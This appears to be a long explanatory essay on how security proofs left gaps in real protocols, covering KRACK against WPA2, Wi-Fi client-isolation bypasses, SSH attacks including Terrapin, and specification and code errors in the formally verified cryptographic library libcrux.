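Radio links lose messages. If message 4 is lost, the access point sends message 3 again because the client may not have received it. The standard requires the client to accept the repeated message, confirm it again, and reinstall the key. Reinstalling the key resets the client's packet counter to zero, even though the client may already have sent packets under that key.

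### How the attack works

The attacker first needs to get between the two devices. Vanhoef and Piessens did this by copying the real access point, including its hardware address, onto a different radio channel and relaying messages between the channels. The copy needs the same address because the two devices would otherwise compute different session keys. At this point the attacker can't read anything yet, but can delay or block any message.

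The attacker relays the first three handshake messages and blocks the fourth. The client has finished its side of the handshake, so it installs the session key and encrypts its first packet under nonce 1. The access point has not received message 4, so it sends message 3 again, and the attacker relays it. Handshake messages carry their own counter, and the client would reject a recording of the original message 3 because its counter value is old. The retransmission has a new value, so the client accepts it, reinstalls the session key, and encrypts its next packet under nonce 1 again.

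Suppose that each packet is a single eight-bit character, and that the session key and nonce 1 give the keystream 10110010.

| | Packet | Keystream | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinstallation | 01000111 (the letter G) | 10110010 | 11110101 |
| After reinstallation | 00110111 (the digit 7) | 10110010 | 10000101 |

As with the duplicate Soviet pads, XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream. Much network traffic is predictable, and an attacker who guesses that the first packet was G can recover the second, the digit 7:

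$$11110101\oplus10000101\oplus01000111=00110111$$

The attacker can control how many nonces repeat by holding back the repeated message 3 and choosing how many packets to let through before the counter resets. They can also disconnect the client and start again. With WPA2's usual encryption mode, the repeated nonces let the attacker decrypt packets and insert malicious content into web pages that have no encryption of their own. With a newer mode called GCMP, a repeated nonce also reveals the key that authenticates packets, so the attacker can forge traffic in both directions. The counter could also reset without an attacker if interference destroyed message 4.

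This version of the attack did not work against Windows and Apple's iOS because, contrary to the standard, they ignored the repeated message 3. A related attack on the handshake that renews the group key still let an attacker replay old broadcasts to them.

The attack was worst on Linux and Android devices that used versions 2.4 and 2.5 of the program wpa_supplicant. These versions cleared the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard suggests. When message 3 arrived again, they installed the all-zero key now in that memory. The attacker then knew the key and didn't need to compare packets. Vanhoef found the flaw in Android 6.0 and later, which ran on about half of Android phones at the time.

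Version 2.6 already included a fix for the bug, but its developers had considered only messages lost to interference. They did not treat the fix as a security matter, so older versions never received it. The fix was also incomplete, because an attacker could still bring back the zero key by forging message 1, the only message without a MAC tag, and inserting it between the two copies of message 3.

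### What the two proofs left between them

A proof by He and colleagues had shown that an attacker never learns the session key and cannot impersonate either side. KRACK breaks neither guarantee. Even on the Android phones, the session key stayed secret because the phone had stopped using it. Jonsson had proved that the encryption is secure if the key is secret and nonces do not repeat. To conclude from these two theorems that Wi-Fi traffic is secret, someone also had to prove that the handshake never makes a nonce repeat. Nobody had tried. As Vanhoef wrote in his conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), "The combination was not proven secure!" An attempt would have failed at the second copy of message 3, and neither existing proof modelled when a device installs a key.

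In *Falling through the KRACKs*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green put much of the blame on the IEEE, which publishes the Wi-Fi standard. Its committees met in private, and researchers had to pay for the standard or wait six months for a free copy, by which time manufacturers had built the design into their products. Green also complained that the standard described the handshake in scattered pseudocode, without formally specifying which messages a device should accept at each point.

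The complaint about access seems stronger than the one about precision. According to Vanhoef, a later amendment to the standard contained a detailed state machine, a diagram of every state a client can be in and what moves it to the next. It explicitly has the client accept a repeated message 3 and install the keys again. Clearer writing would therefore have helped manufacturers implement the flaw as specified, whereas free access might have let more people notice it.

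Green thought the handshake proof was good work and probably correct. He believed nobody had examined the two parts together because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of parts, beyond what people can check by hand. He proposed having machines verify protocols, preferably along with the source code. One commenter on the post disagreed, and thought joining the two proofs would have been easy if the standards committee had demanded it.

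In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the formal verification company Galois defended the WPA2 proofs. It compared finding flaws in a system to a team pressing air bubbles out from under an adhesive sheet without looking. Someone who has smoothed one corner thoroughly can tell the next person to skip it, but someone who has pressed at random has little to pass on. On this view, the WPA2 proofs had cleared two areas and showed where to look next. Galois also criticised its own field for announcing "we have proved this protocol secure" when the theorem covers much less, because such claims discourage people from checking the rest.

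The Galois account fairly describes what a proof can do, but for twelve years nobody seems to have used these proofs that way. Galois also wrote that the models in the proofs matched the standard as far as anyone then knew. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, later found that the 2005 model did not. It left out the loops that repeated messages cause in the handshake, and it included a claim that the group key's counter only ever goes up, which is untrue of devices that follow the standard. It also left out the properties of the encryption and the other counters. Any one of these simplifications was enough to hide KRACK. The theorem was true of the protocol in the model, which differed slightly from WPA2.

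### Proving the parts together

The first repairs were not proven secure either. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) showed how to bypass it using a power-saving feature. A client misses any change of group key while it sleeps, so the access point sends it the current key when it wakes up. An attacker could mix these wake-up messages with ordinary handshake messages to make a client install a new group key and then reinstall an older one. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for a formal model of the standard.

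Cremers and colleagues built one with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about protocols. The user writes each step a device can take as a rule, such as "in this state, on receiving this message, send that reply and move to that state". Tamarin assumes an attacker who can read, block, replay or invent any message on the network. It looks for a sequence of steps that violates a stated property, and returns either an attack or a proof that none exists in the model for any number of devices and sessions.

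Tamarin models had traditionally treated encryption as perfect, so that only someone with the key could read a message, and therefore could not show why repeating a nonce matters. The researchers added a rule that gives the attacker the key as soon as two different messages are sent under the same key and nonce. Real attackers usually get only the keystream, so a proof under this rule also covers weaker attackers. The researchers also modelled the sleep feature, the renewal of group keys and the repeated messages. Without the countermeasures, the model was vulnerable to KRACK.

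Two changes were enough for the proofs to work. A client must not reset the counter of a key it is currently using, and it must delete its group key before going to sleep. With both changes, Cremers and colleagues proved that the master, session and group keys stay secret, and that when one side completes a handshake, the other side has taken part in the same handshake and agrees on the keys. The argument needed about 70 intermediate theorems, three of which Tamarin checked with human guidance. Checking them all took around two hours on an eight-core machine, nearly all of it spent on two theorems about nonces not repeating. The commenter on Green's blog was right that people could prove the parts together, but doing so was not easy, and by 2020 the researchers knew which attack the model had to include.

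They acknowledged that the model leaves out side channels, mistakes in particular products and the rest of the Wi-Fi standard. Based on their reading of the standard, it also assumes that a device never runs the main handshake and a group-key renewal at the same time in one session. They neither proved nor disproved that an attacker could still make a client reinstall a group key and accept old broadcasts. Attackers can also still guess weak passwords, because WPA2's design makes this unavoidable. The theorem about group keys assumes that the attacker has not obtained any client's master key, so it does not cover an attacker who is a legitimate user of the network.

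### Attackers with a password, and without one

Cafés, hotels and universities let strangers onto the same network, and many rely on a feature called *client isolation* to stop them from attacking each other. In *AirSnitch* (2026), Zhou, Pu, Vanhoef and colleagues tested this feature on eleven routers and router systems and on two university networks, and got around it in every case.

One attack uses the group key, which every client receives when it joins. The attacker takes a packet meant for one victim, wraps it in a broadcast encrypted with the group key, and transmits it as if it came from the access point. The packet never passes through the access point, so the access point cannot block it. Passpoint, a standard for public hotspots, is designed to prevent this by giving each client a different random group key in the four-message handshake. But it does not require this when the network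 renews the key, so an attacker can wait for the renewal and receive the real group key.

Another method intercepts the victim's incoming traffic. A single access point often runs several networks, such as one for staff and one for guests. The attacker joins the guest network using the victim's hardware address, and the access point's internal switch starts sending the victim's incoming traffic there, encrypted with the attacker's session key. If the guest network has no encryption, the access point transmits the traffic unencrypted. The researchers intercepted traffic this way at a university, targeting their own device on a network where each user has a separate login. As with KRACK, the victim's session key stayed secret, but the access point stopped using it to encrypt the incoming traffic.

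Tamarin could probably handle a model with a dishonest user and a switch, but someone would first have to define the isolation it should test, because the Wi-Fi standard doesn't. Each manufacturer decides what to block. Businesses that depend on isolation are relying on "a fake sense of security", according to a statement from UC Riverside (2026), where most of the team works. Two open-source router systems, OpenWrt and DD-WRT, did better than others. They stopped guests from intercepting traffic on the main network when the researchers gave each network its own internal switch.

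*One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (Kaiser, 2026), published in October, describes a flaw in Broadcom's code for Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a feature for adding devices without typing the password. When the code reassembles a setup message that arrives in pieces, it can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Anyone in radio range can use this to run their own program on the router, without first joining the network. In one demonstration, Kaiser's program read the Wi-Fi password from the router's storage and sent it back, and Kaiser then used it to join the network. The Tamarin proof does not rule this out, because its guarantee that the session key is secret applies only if the attacker has not obtained the master key.

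The faulty code dates from 2010 or earlier. Kaiser found the flaw in less than a week with the help of AI models, and estimates it would otherwise have taken months. Broadcom says it fixed the problem in 2018, but the fix never reached the routers (Amir, 2026, *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk*). Kaiser calls that patch incomplete, and blames its poor uptake on Broadcom's refusal to announce the flaw publicly. By a rough estimate, more than 1.5 million routers in Belgium alone are affected. On 15 October 2026, the day before Kaiser published the details, none of the affected models there had received a patch.

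## SSH: proved secure, broken, proved again and broken again

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote servers and run commands on them. Tatu Ylönen created it in 1995 to replace login tools that sent everything unencrypted, and by 2023 more than 15 million servers on the open internet accepted SSH connections. Cryptographers published proofs about its encryption in 2002, and in 2009 an attack exploited something their model had left out. They wrote new proofs in more detailed models, but in 2023 another attack succeeded despite them. The SSH proofs have gone through two rounds of attack and revision, so they give a better idea of how much a revised proof helps than WPA2's proofs, which KRACK tested once.

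### The packet format and the 2002 proofs

An SSH packet begins with a four-byte length, which tells the receiver how long the rest of the packet is. The rest consists of one byte giving the amount of padding, the message, and between 4 and 255 bytes of random padding to complete the last block. In the original design, the sender encrypts all of this. Encrypting the length makes it harder for an eavesdropper to see where one packet ends and the next begins. The sender then appends a MAC tag, computed from the unencrypted packet and a *sequence number*. The sequence number isn't sent. Each side counts packets itself, so if someone deletes, repeats or reorders them, the receiver's number for a packet won't match the sender's and the tag check will fail.

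Most ciphers in the original standard ran in CBC mode, which mixes each block of plaintext with the ciphertext block before it. If $E$ and $D$ are encryption and decryption under the session key, $p_i$ is a plaintext block and $c_i$ is its ciphertext, then

$$c_i=E(c_{i-1}\oplus p_i),\qquad p_i=c_{i-1}\oplus D(c_i)$$

The first block of a packet has no earlier block in the same packet, so SSH uses $v$, the last ciphertext block of the previous packet.

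In February 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that an eavesdropper sees $v$ before the sender uses it. Suppose the eavesdropper suspects that an earlier block $p_i$ had the value $g$, and can get the sender to encrypt $g\oplus c_{i-1}\oplus v$ as the next block. The two copies of $v$ cancel, so the cipher receives $g\oplus c_{i-1}$, and the output equals $c_i$ exactly when the guess is right. Details of the packet format seem to prevent this attack in practice, but it still counts as a break in the encryption game.

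Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, proposed several small changes to SSH and proved the modified versions secure. The proofs cover both secrecy and tampering, even when an attacker can submit altered packets for decryption. One modified version, SSH-$NPC, replaces $v$ with a fresh random block sent with each packet. Another uses *counter mode* instead of CBC, which XORs each packet with a keystream, as WPA2 does.

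### Measuring the length field

An SSH receiver has to decrypt the first block of a packet to find out how much data to wait for, and it cannot check the MAC tag until all the data has arrived. It therefore acts on the length before knowing whether the packet is genuine. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed how to use this to read encrypted data.

The attacker records a ciphertext block $c_i$ whose plaintext they want, along with the block before it. When the connection is quiet, they send $c_i$ to the server as if it were the first block of a new packet. The server decrypts it to $p'=v\oplus D(c_i)$. Since $D(c_i)=c_{i-1}\oplus p_i$, the wanted plaintext is

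$$p_i=c_{i-1}\oplus v\oplus p'$$

The attacker has seen $c_{i-1}$ and $v$ on the network and needs only $p'$. The server reads the first 32 bits of $p'$ as a packet length and waits for that much data. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the server reports a bad MAC tag, and the number of blocks gives the length.

Suppose the block holds part of a password, and the server reads a length of 107,276 bytes. The first four bytes of each block, in hexadecimal, might be:

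| | First 32 bits |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext block before the target, $c_{i-1}$ | 1A 2B 3C 4D |
| Last ciphertext block of the previous packet, $v$ | 6A 4B EC 32 |
| Length that the server read, from $p'$ | 00 01 A3 0C |
| XOR of the three | 70 61 73 73, the letters "pass" |

A random 32-bit length averages $2^{31}$ bytes, or two gigabytes. With 16-byte blocks, the attacker would have to send about $2^{31}/2^4=2^{27}$ blocks, but the attack would always succeed.

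OpenSSH, which with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH software on the internet, rejected implausible lengths before waiting for data. This made the attack cheaper but much less likely to work:

- The length had to be between 5 and $2^{18}$. A random 32-bit number is that small only if its first 14 bits are all zero, which has a probability of $2^{-14}$, or one in 16,384. OpenSSH sent an error message if this check failed but not if the next one did, so the attacker could tell when the length had passed and learned 14 bits of plaintext.
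- The packet also had to fill a whole number of blocks, which for AES fixes the last 4 bits of the length. The probability of passing both checks is $2^{-18}$, or one in 262,144. The server then waited for more data, at most $2^{14}$ blocks, and counting them revealed the remaining 14 bits, making 32 in all.

A blind guess at 14 bits is just as likely to be right, but the guesser would not know when it was. Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack is most useful against a program that reconnects automatically and sends the same password in the same place each time. Against such a program, an attacker who chooses when to inject a block can recover 32 bits within about 16,400 connections.

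The researchers recovered 14 bits several times from an ordinary OpenSSH server. They recovered 32 bits only after altering the server so that lengths passed the first check more often. An attack on a real password would have been slow and easy to notice, but the proofs were supposed to rule out any such attack.

### What the model left out

In the 2002 model, decryption takes a complete packet and returns either a message or a single error symbol. The model leaves out the length field. A real server receives a packet in pieces and can reject it at several points. The attacker learns something by seeing which error comes back, or that the server is still waiting. Bellare and colleagues knew that decryption could fail in different ways, but their model gave the attacker the same symbol for each failure.

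The random block in SSH-$NPC would have made the attack easier, because it travels with the packet and the attacker can choose it instead of waiting for a suitable $v$. OpenSSH did not use this version, but Albrecht and colleagues showed that if its developers had added it in the natural way, an attacker could have won the encryption game every time. The attacker picks two messages, one with a valid packet length at the start of its second block and the other with zeros there. They then send the first two ciphertext blocks back as the start of a new packet. If the server waits for more data, the encrypted message was the one with the valid length.

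Counter mode resisted the attack. Its keystream depends on a block's position, so a block that the attacker moves decrypts to something unrelated to the original text. Encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the MAC tag from the ciphertext instead of the plaintext, has a general security proof. But it would not have helped while the length stayed encrypted, because the receiver would still have to act on the length before checking the tag.

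### Proofs in richer models

In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010), Paterson and Watson built a model in which data arrives in pieces and the receiver stores it until a packet is complete. They proved that SSH in counter mode is secure in this model, under reasonable assumptions about the cipher and the MAC. Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues generalised the model in 2012.

In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that no scheme could meet the 2012 definition of secrecy, because it allowed a trivial attack on all of them. They repaired the definition, added one that covers tampering, and proved that three newer ways of protecting packets were secure: AES-GCM, Encrypt-then-MAC, and ChaCha20-Poly1305, which combines a fast stream cipher with a fast MAC and had become OpenSSH's default in 2015. They worked from detailed descriptions that they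 extracted from OpenSSH's source code, and in the process found that OpenSSH checked the MAC tag at the wrong point in Encrypt-then-MAC. OpenSSH's developers fixed this.

They also broke OpenSSH's repair for CBC mode. Since 2009, OpenSSH had responded to any error by reading until $2^{18}$ bytes had arrived, then computing a MAC and disconnecting, so that an attacker could learn nothing by counting bytes. But if a packet passed both length checks and then failed its MAC check, OpenSSH computed a MAC twice instead of once. In a test on a single machine, the second computation raised the processing time from about 880 to 1,500 microseconds. An attacker who can measure the difference learns 18 bits of plaintext about once in $2^{19}$ attempts. OpenSSH reduced the difference in August 2016, but the researchers thought the simplest fix was to stop using CBC.

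Many servers had not even received the 2009 repairs. In a scan in late 2015, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the original attack. Another 886,449 servers were vulnerable to a variant of it. These ran Dropbear, a small SSH program common on routers. Dropbear had made counter mode its default in 2008, so nearly all of these servers were running software at least seven years old.

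### Terrapin

*Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that someone who controls the network between client and server can delete packets from the start of the encrypted connection without decrypting anything and without either side noticing.

In SSH's original design, sequence numbers start at zero when the connection opens and do not reset when encryption begins, so they also count the unencrypted handshake packets, which have no MAC tags. The server signs a hash of the important handshake messages, but the hash leaves out others, including IGNORE. SSH software may send IGNORE at any time to disguise traffic patterns, and the receiver must always accept it but takes no action. An attacker can insert an IGNORE message into the handshake, which only raises the receiver's count by one.

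The table follows an example in *SSH Strict KEX extension*, a draft standard by Damien Miller of OpenSSH. After the handshake, the server sends two encrypted packets, and the attacker deletes the first.

| Packet sent to the client | Server's count | Client's count, no attack | Client's count, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEXINIT, lists of algorithms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IGNORE, inserted by the attacker | | | 1 |
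| ECDH_REPLY, key exchange | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NEWKEYS, after which encryption starts | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| EXT_INFO, encrypted | 3 | 3 | deleted |
| SERVICE_ACCEPT, encrypted | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When SERVICE_ACCEPT arrives, both counts are 4, so its tag is valid. To delete $N$ packets, the attacker inserts $N$ messages before encryption starts. If the server's count is then $n$, the client's is $n+N$, and the server's count reaches $n+N$ after it sends the $N$ packets that the attacker deletes.

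How well the attack works depends on the encryption mode. With ChaCha20-Poly1305, only the sequence number changes from packet to packet, so everything after the gap decrypts correctly and the attack always succeeds. With CBC and Encrypt-then-MAC, the tag is still valid, but the first block after the gap decrypts to random data. Some programs ignore packets they don't recognise, so the attack can still succeed, and it did between 0.03% and 84% of the time in the researchers' tests. SSH's original design computes the tag from the plaintext, so the random data fails the tag check and the attack stops. AES-GCM is also safe, because it departs from the SSH standard and keeps its own counter.

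The vulnerable modes were therefore among those that OpenSSH added in 2012 and 2013 and the 2016 paper proved secure. In October 2023, Bäumer and colleagues scanned 15.2 million servers and found that 71.6% supported a vulnerable mode and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

The damage is usually small. If the attacker deletes SERVICE_ACCEPT, the login stalls, so in practice they can remove only EXT_INFO, an optional message about extra features. Without it, the client may use a weaker signature algorithm to log in, and OpenSSH 9.5 does not turn on its defence against attackers who infer keystrokes from packet timing. The damage was worse in AsyncSSH, a Python library whose server accepted login requests during the handshake. An attacker with an account on the same server could insert their own login request, so that the victim unknowingly logged in to the attacker's account and the attacker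 could read everything the victim typed.

### The assumption about counters

The 2002 and 2016 proofs both assume that the counters on the two sides are zero when encryption starts. The proofs would still work with another starting value, provided that both sides had the same one and the attacker could not influence it. In real SSH, the attacker can choose the difference between the two counters. The 2016 paper left out the algorithm descriptions that show the counters starting at zero, and they appeared four years later in Torben Hansen's doctoral thesis.

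Other researchers had proved results about the handshake, but as with WPA2, they had analysed it separately from the encrypted connection. In 2012, David Cadé and Bruno Blanchet analysed SSH with a proof tool called CryptoVerif. The tool could not store a changing counter, so their model let the attacker supply the sequence numbers. That attacker could have carried out Terrapin, but they were proving that the session key stays secret and that the client reaches the right server, and did not check whether packets could go missing.

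In 2015 Cédric Fournet warned the group designing TLS 1.3 that its draft allowed a similar deletion, because it no longer reset sequence numbers when the keys changed. He thought the attack would probably make the handshake fail, but the group restored the reset anyway. SSH had the same weakness for another eight years.

### Strict key exchange

OpenSSH's repair, called *strict key exchange*, has two rules. Each side must disconnect if it receives an unneeded message during the first handshake, and each must reset its counters to zero when it switches to new keys. In the example above, EXT_INFO would then be packet 0 and SERVICE_ACCEPT packet 1. If the attacker deleted EXT_INFO, the client would check packet 1 against a count of 0 and reject it. The reset also makes the assumption in the proofs true, so they apply to SSH again without change.

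Each side announces its support for the repair in its list of algorithms. The attacker cannot remove the announcement, because the server's signature covers those lists. But the repair works only if both sides support it, so a patched server is still vulnerable when an old client connects. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 software makers the researchers contacted had released patches, and a scan in January had found more than 3.4 million patched servers. The monitoring group Shadowserver counted almost 11 million vulnerable servers around the same time, over half of those it could reach, according to ITPro's *11 million SSH servers are at risk of Terrapin attacks*. The researchers' website, *Terrapin Attack*, predicts that the problem will last for many years. In early 2026 the IETF, which publishes the SSH standard, still listed the repair, called strict key exchange, as a working draft.

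### How servers implemented the repair

Ordinary tests don't reveal that a server breaks the rule by accepting unnecessary messages, because an honest client never sends them. In *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025), Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues looked for such errors in ten SSH servers. Their program sends a server many sequences of messages, drawn from 94 types, and uses the replies to work out a diagram of the server's states. It tries every way of adding one or two messages to a normal handshake, which makes 133,011 sequences for the shortest handshakes.

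Seven of the ten servers broke the rules, though some of the errors were harmless. OpenSSH and Go's SSH library followed the specification exactly. Bitvise waited until the end of the handshake to disconnect, which is just as safe. Dropbear stopped enforcing the rule slightly too early, after resetting its own counter but before the client had switched to the new keys. An attacker could then make the counts differ again, so the assumption in the proofs fails for Dropbear despite the reset.

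Strict key exchange, which was meant as a repair, made one attack easier on Tectia, a commercial server from the company that Ylönen founded. Like AsyncSSH before it, Tectia accepted login requests during the handshake, so an attacker could log a victim in to the attacker's account. Without strict key exchange, inserting a message normally leaves the two sides' message counts unequal, and the attacker has to find a packet to delete so that they match again. Strict key exchange resets the counts, so if the server fails to reject unnecessary messages, the attacker can insert as many as they like without deleting any.

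The most serious flaw was in the SSH server that comes with Erlang, a programming platform used in telecoms equipment. The server ran commands sent during the handshake, before the client had logged in, so anyone who could reach it could run their own code on it. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and Cisco and NetApp published lists of affected products. A correct proof about SSH's encryption could not have ruled it out, because the attacker connects as a client and uses the encryption as intended. The researchers found the flaw by testing messages that no honest client would send.

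Tectia and Erlang have released fixes. To stop attackers inserting messages, the researchers also want each side to send a MAC of the entire handshake as it saw it, as TLS does. If an attacker had inserted or removed anything, the two versions would differ. The MAC would also protect AES-GCM connections without strict key exchange, where an attacker can insert handshake messages because AES-GCM doesn't use the sequence number. It would be harder to add than a counter reset, because messages from the two sides can cross on the network and both sides would have to agree on an order. It would not have stopped the attack on Erlang, where the attacker knows the whole handshake and can compute a valid MAC.

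In slides titled *SSH*, Miller calls strict key exchange a "complete fix" for Terrapin but agrees that a check on the whole handshake would be stronger. Without such a check, for example, some programs might not notice if an attacker added data to the end of a permitted message.

### Whether SSH became safer

The 2002 work made SSH safer, mainly through counter mode. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre wrote counter mode into an SSH standard in 2006, and with the original kind of MAC tag it resisted both the 2009 attack and Terrapin. SSH-$NPC also had a proof, but it would have given the 2009 attacker more control. A vendor could not have told from the 2002 paper's theorems which scheme would resist later attacks.

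The next round is harder to judge. Servers that moved away from CBC were no longer exposed to an attack that could reveal part of a password, but many moved to ChaCha20-Poly1305, which, unlike the old combination of CBC and a tag on the plaintext, was vulnerable to Terrapin. For most users this was still an improvement, because losing an optional message is much less serious than revealing part of a password. Miller says that SSH, which was designed in the 1990s and became a standard without a security proof, has "done pretty well" apart from CBC, and that Terrapin has had little practical effect.

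Strict key exchange clearly improves security between two programs that implement it correctly, but it made Tectia's customers less secure until the company fixed the server. Later proofs have also had to account for Terrapin. *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Analysis of SSH* (2025) analyses the protocol with key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, and its proof assumes that both sides have fixed Terrapin. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk think that 25 years of added features have made the current version of SSH too complicated to analyse reliably. They would redesign it from scratch, with protocol analysts and programmers working together as they did on TLS 1.3.

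## Verified code: libcrux, lean-zip and the proof checkers

Many of the flaws that Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues found in SSH servers were programming errors. A proof can rule out such errors only if it covers the program itself, not just the protocol, and developers rarely verify everything they ship. The *verification boundary* separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code that users trust without them. In 2026 researchers found errors in code outside this boundary, in specifications that proofs relied on, and in the software that checks proofs.

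### Unverified code in libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library, written in Rust, from the company Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, the post-quantum method for agreeing on keys that NIST chose as a standard, and ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. Signal and OpenSSH both use its ML-KEM code. Cryspen's marketing called the library formally verified and promised "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, also calls Cryspen "CE Labs".

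One of the nine made decryption fail in Signal, the messaging app. Kobeissi reports that libcrux's portable ML-KEM code and its faster versions for particular processors did not use the same byte order. Computers can store the bytes of a number in either order. The 16-bit number 2 is 02 00 with the least significant byte first and 00 02 with the most significant byte first, and a program that assumes the wrong order reads it as 512.

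Signal's protocol replaces its keys throughout a conversation and splits ML-KEM encryption into two steps. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that a sender can compute the first part of the ciphertext before receiving the whole public key. The sender's phone must save some intermediate values until it can compute the second part. A copy of Signal's code published on Docs.rs as *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* stores these values as a plain string of bytes. If the code that saves the values and the code that loads them used different byte orders, the values would be corrupted. A proof about ML-KEM's arithmetic would not rule this out, because it applies only once the program has read the right numbers. A test that saves and loads the values with the same version of the code can also miss a byte-order error, since both steps may use the same wrong order.

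A separate byte-order bug in libcrux affected OpenSSH. A function that should write a 64-bit number with the least significant byte first did so only on processors that already store numbers that way. AlmaLinux's *openssh 9.9p1 mlkembe.patch* fixes this by adding one line that converts the number to the right byte order.

Other flaws were more serious for security. hpke-rs took its nonces from a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages under one key, the counter would return to zero and the nonces would repeat, as they did in KRACK. The code checked for this, but it compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach.

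An ML-DSA signature contains a list of numbers, and the verifier must reject the signature if any of them is too large. With the smallest parameters, the format can hold numbers up to 131,072, and the standard requires every number to be below 130,994. libcrux used a limit of 262,066 instead, so the check never rejected anything. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), the code had a 2 where the formula needed a 1. A dishonest signer could have produced signatures that libcrux accepts and every correct program rejects. Cryspen fixed the bug in March 2026.

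### A wrong constant in a specification

A proof that code meets its specification is useful only if the specification is right. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328, and it saves space by rounding them to $d$ bits. To decompress a $d$-bit number $y$, the recipient multiplies it by $3329/2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs do this by adding half the divisor before dividing, then discarding the remainder:

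$$\text{Decompress}_d(y)=\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,y+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor$$

libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. That is the right number for compression, which divides by 3,329, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* suggests that the author had copied it from the compression function just above.

| $d$ | $y$ | Result in the standard | Result in libcrux's specification |
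|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The error matters most when $d=1$, which ML-KEM uses for the bits of the secret. Encryption adds noise to each number, so the standard turns a 0 bit into 0 and a 1 bit into 1,665, which are as far apart as possible when numbers wrap around at 3,329. The recipient reads anything from 833 to 2,496 as a 1 and everything else as a 0. The specification instead uses 832 and 2,496, which are each at the edge of their range, so adding 1 would flip the bit. Anyone who ran a program written from this specification would have noticed immediately.

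Symbolic Software also wrote that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input. This is true for four of the five values of $d$ that ML-KEM uses, but for $d=11$ the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

libcrux's Rust code had the right constant, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed. Nobody saw it fail, because the build settings *admitted* the relevant module, which means that the proof tool F* accepted the module's claims without checking them. Cryspen's status file nevertheless listed the module's correctness as proved. The wrong constant had been there since August 2024.

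Symbolic Software found an error in the ML-DSA specification that would have survived even if Cryspen had run every proof. A function meant to describe multiplying $x$ by $y$ multiplied $x$ by itself, which makes $3\times0$ equal to 9. The developers had hidden this definition from the automatic prover and given the prover a list of properties to use instead, such as anything times zero being zero. Nobody had proved these properties, which are true of multiplication but not of this function, and F* accepted them as axioms. No signature came out wrong, because the processor does the real multiplication, but any proof that relied on those axioms gave much less assurance than it seemed to.

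### What HACL* shows, and what compilers undo

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the early criticism on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. It can rule out memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and wrong results, such as those caused by a forgotten carry in a long addition. Tools that analyse assembly code can also rule out some side channels.

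Verification would have caught a serious bug in wolfSSL, another cryptographic library. An ML-KEM recipient has to re-encrypt the message it recovered and check that the result matches the ciphertext it received. wolfSSL did this check in hand-written assembly, and its version for Intel processors compared only 1,536 of the 1,568 bytes. Das (2026) showed that an attacker who varies the other 32 bytes and watches the results can recover the secret key. An attempt to prove that the assembly meets the ML-KEM standard would have failed.

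Bhargavan's main evidence is HACL*, an older library that he helped to build and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote and verified 245,000 lines of F*, from which they generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The compiler adds 1,800 lines of unverified C support code. Between 2017 and 2026 the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Most of the bugs Bhargavan describes, however, were in the support code, which is little more than 1% of the C and assembly. Users found these bugs, for instance in how the code handles byte order on processors that the project did not test.

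Bhargavan acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux. One was in fallback code for ARM processors that lack a certain instruction. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) records that the code passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted SHA-3 hashes and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had noticed that the same seed gave different keys on two machines. Bhargavan had written the fallback himself and had tested only on newer machines that never ran it. The other bug was in unverified, hand-written code that connects libcrux to HACL*. Bhargavan wrote that so far "no bugs have been found" in the verified code.

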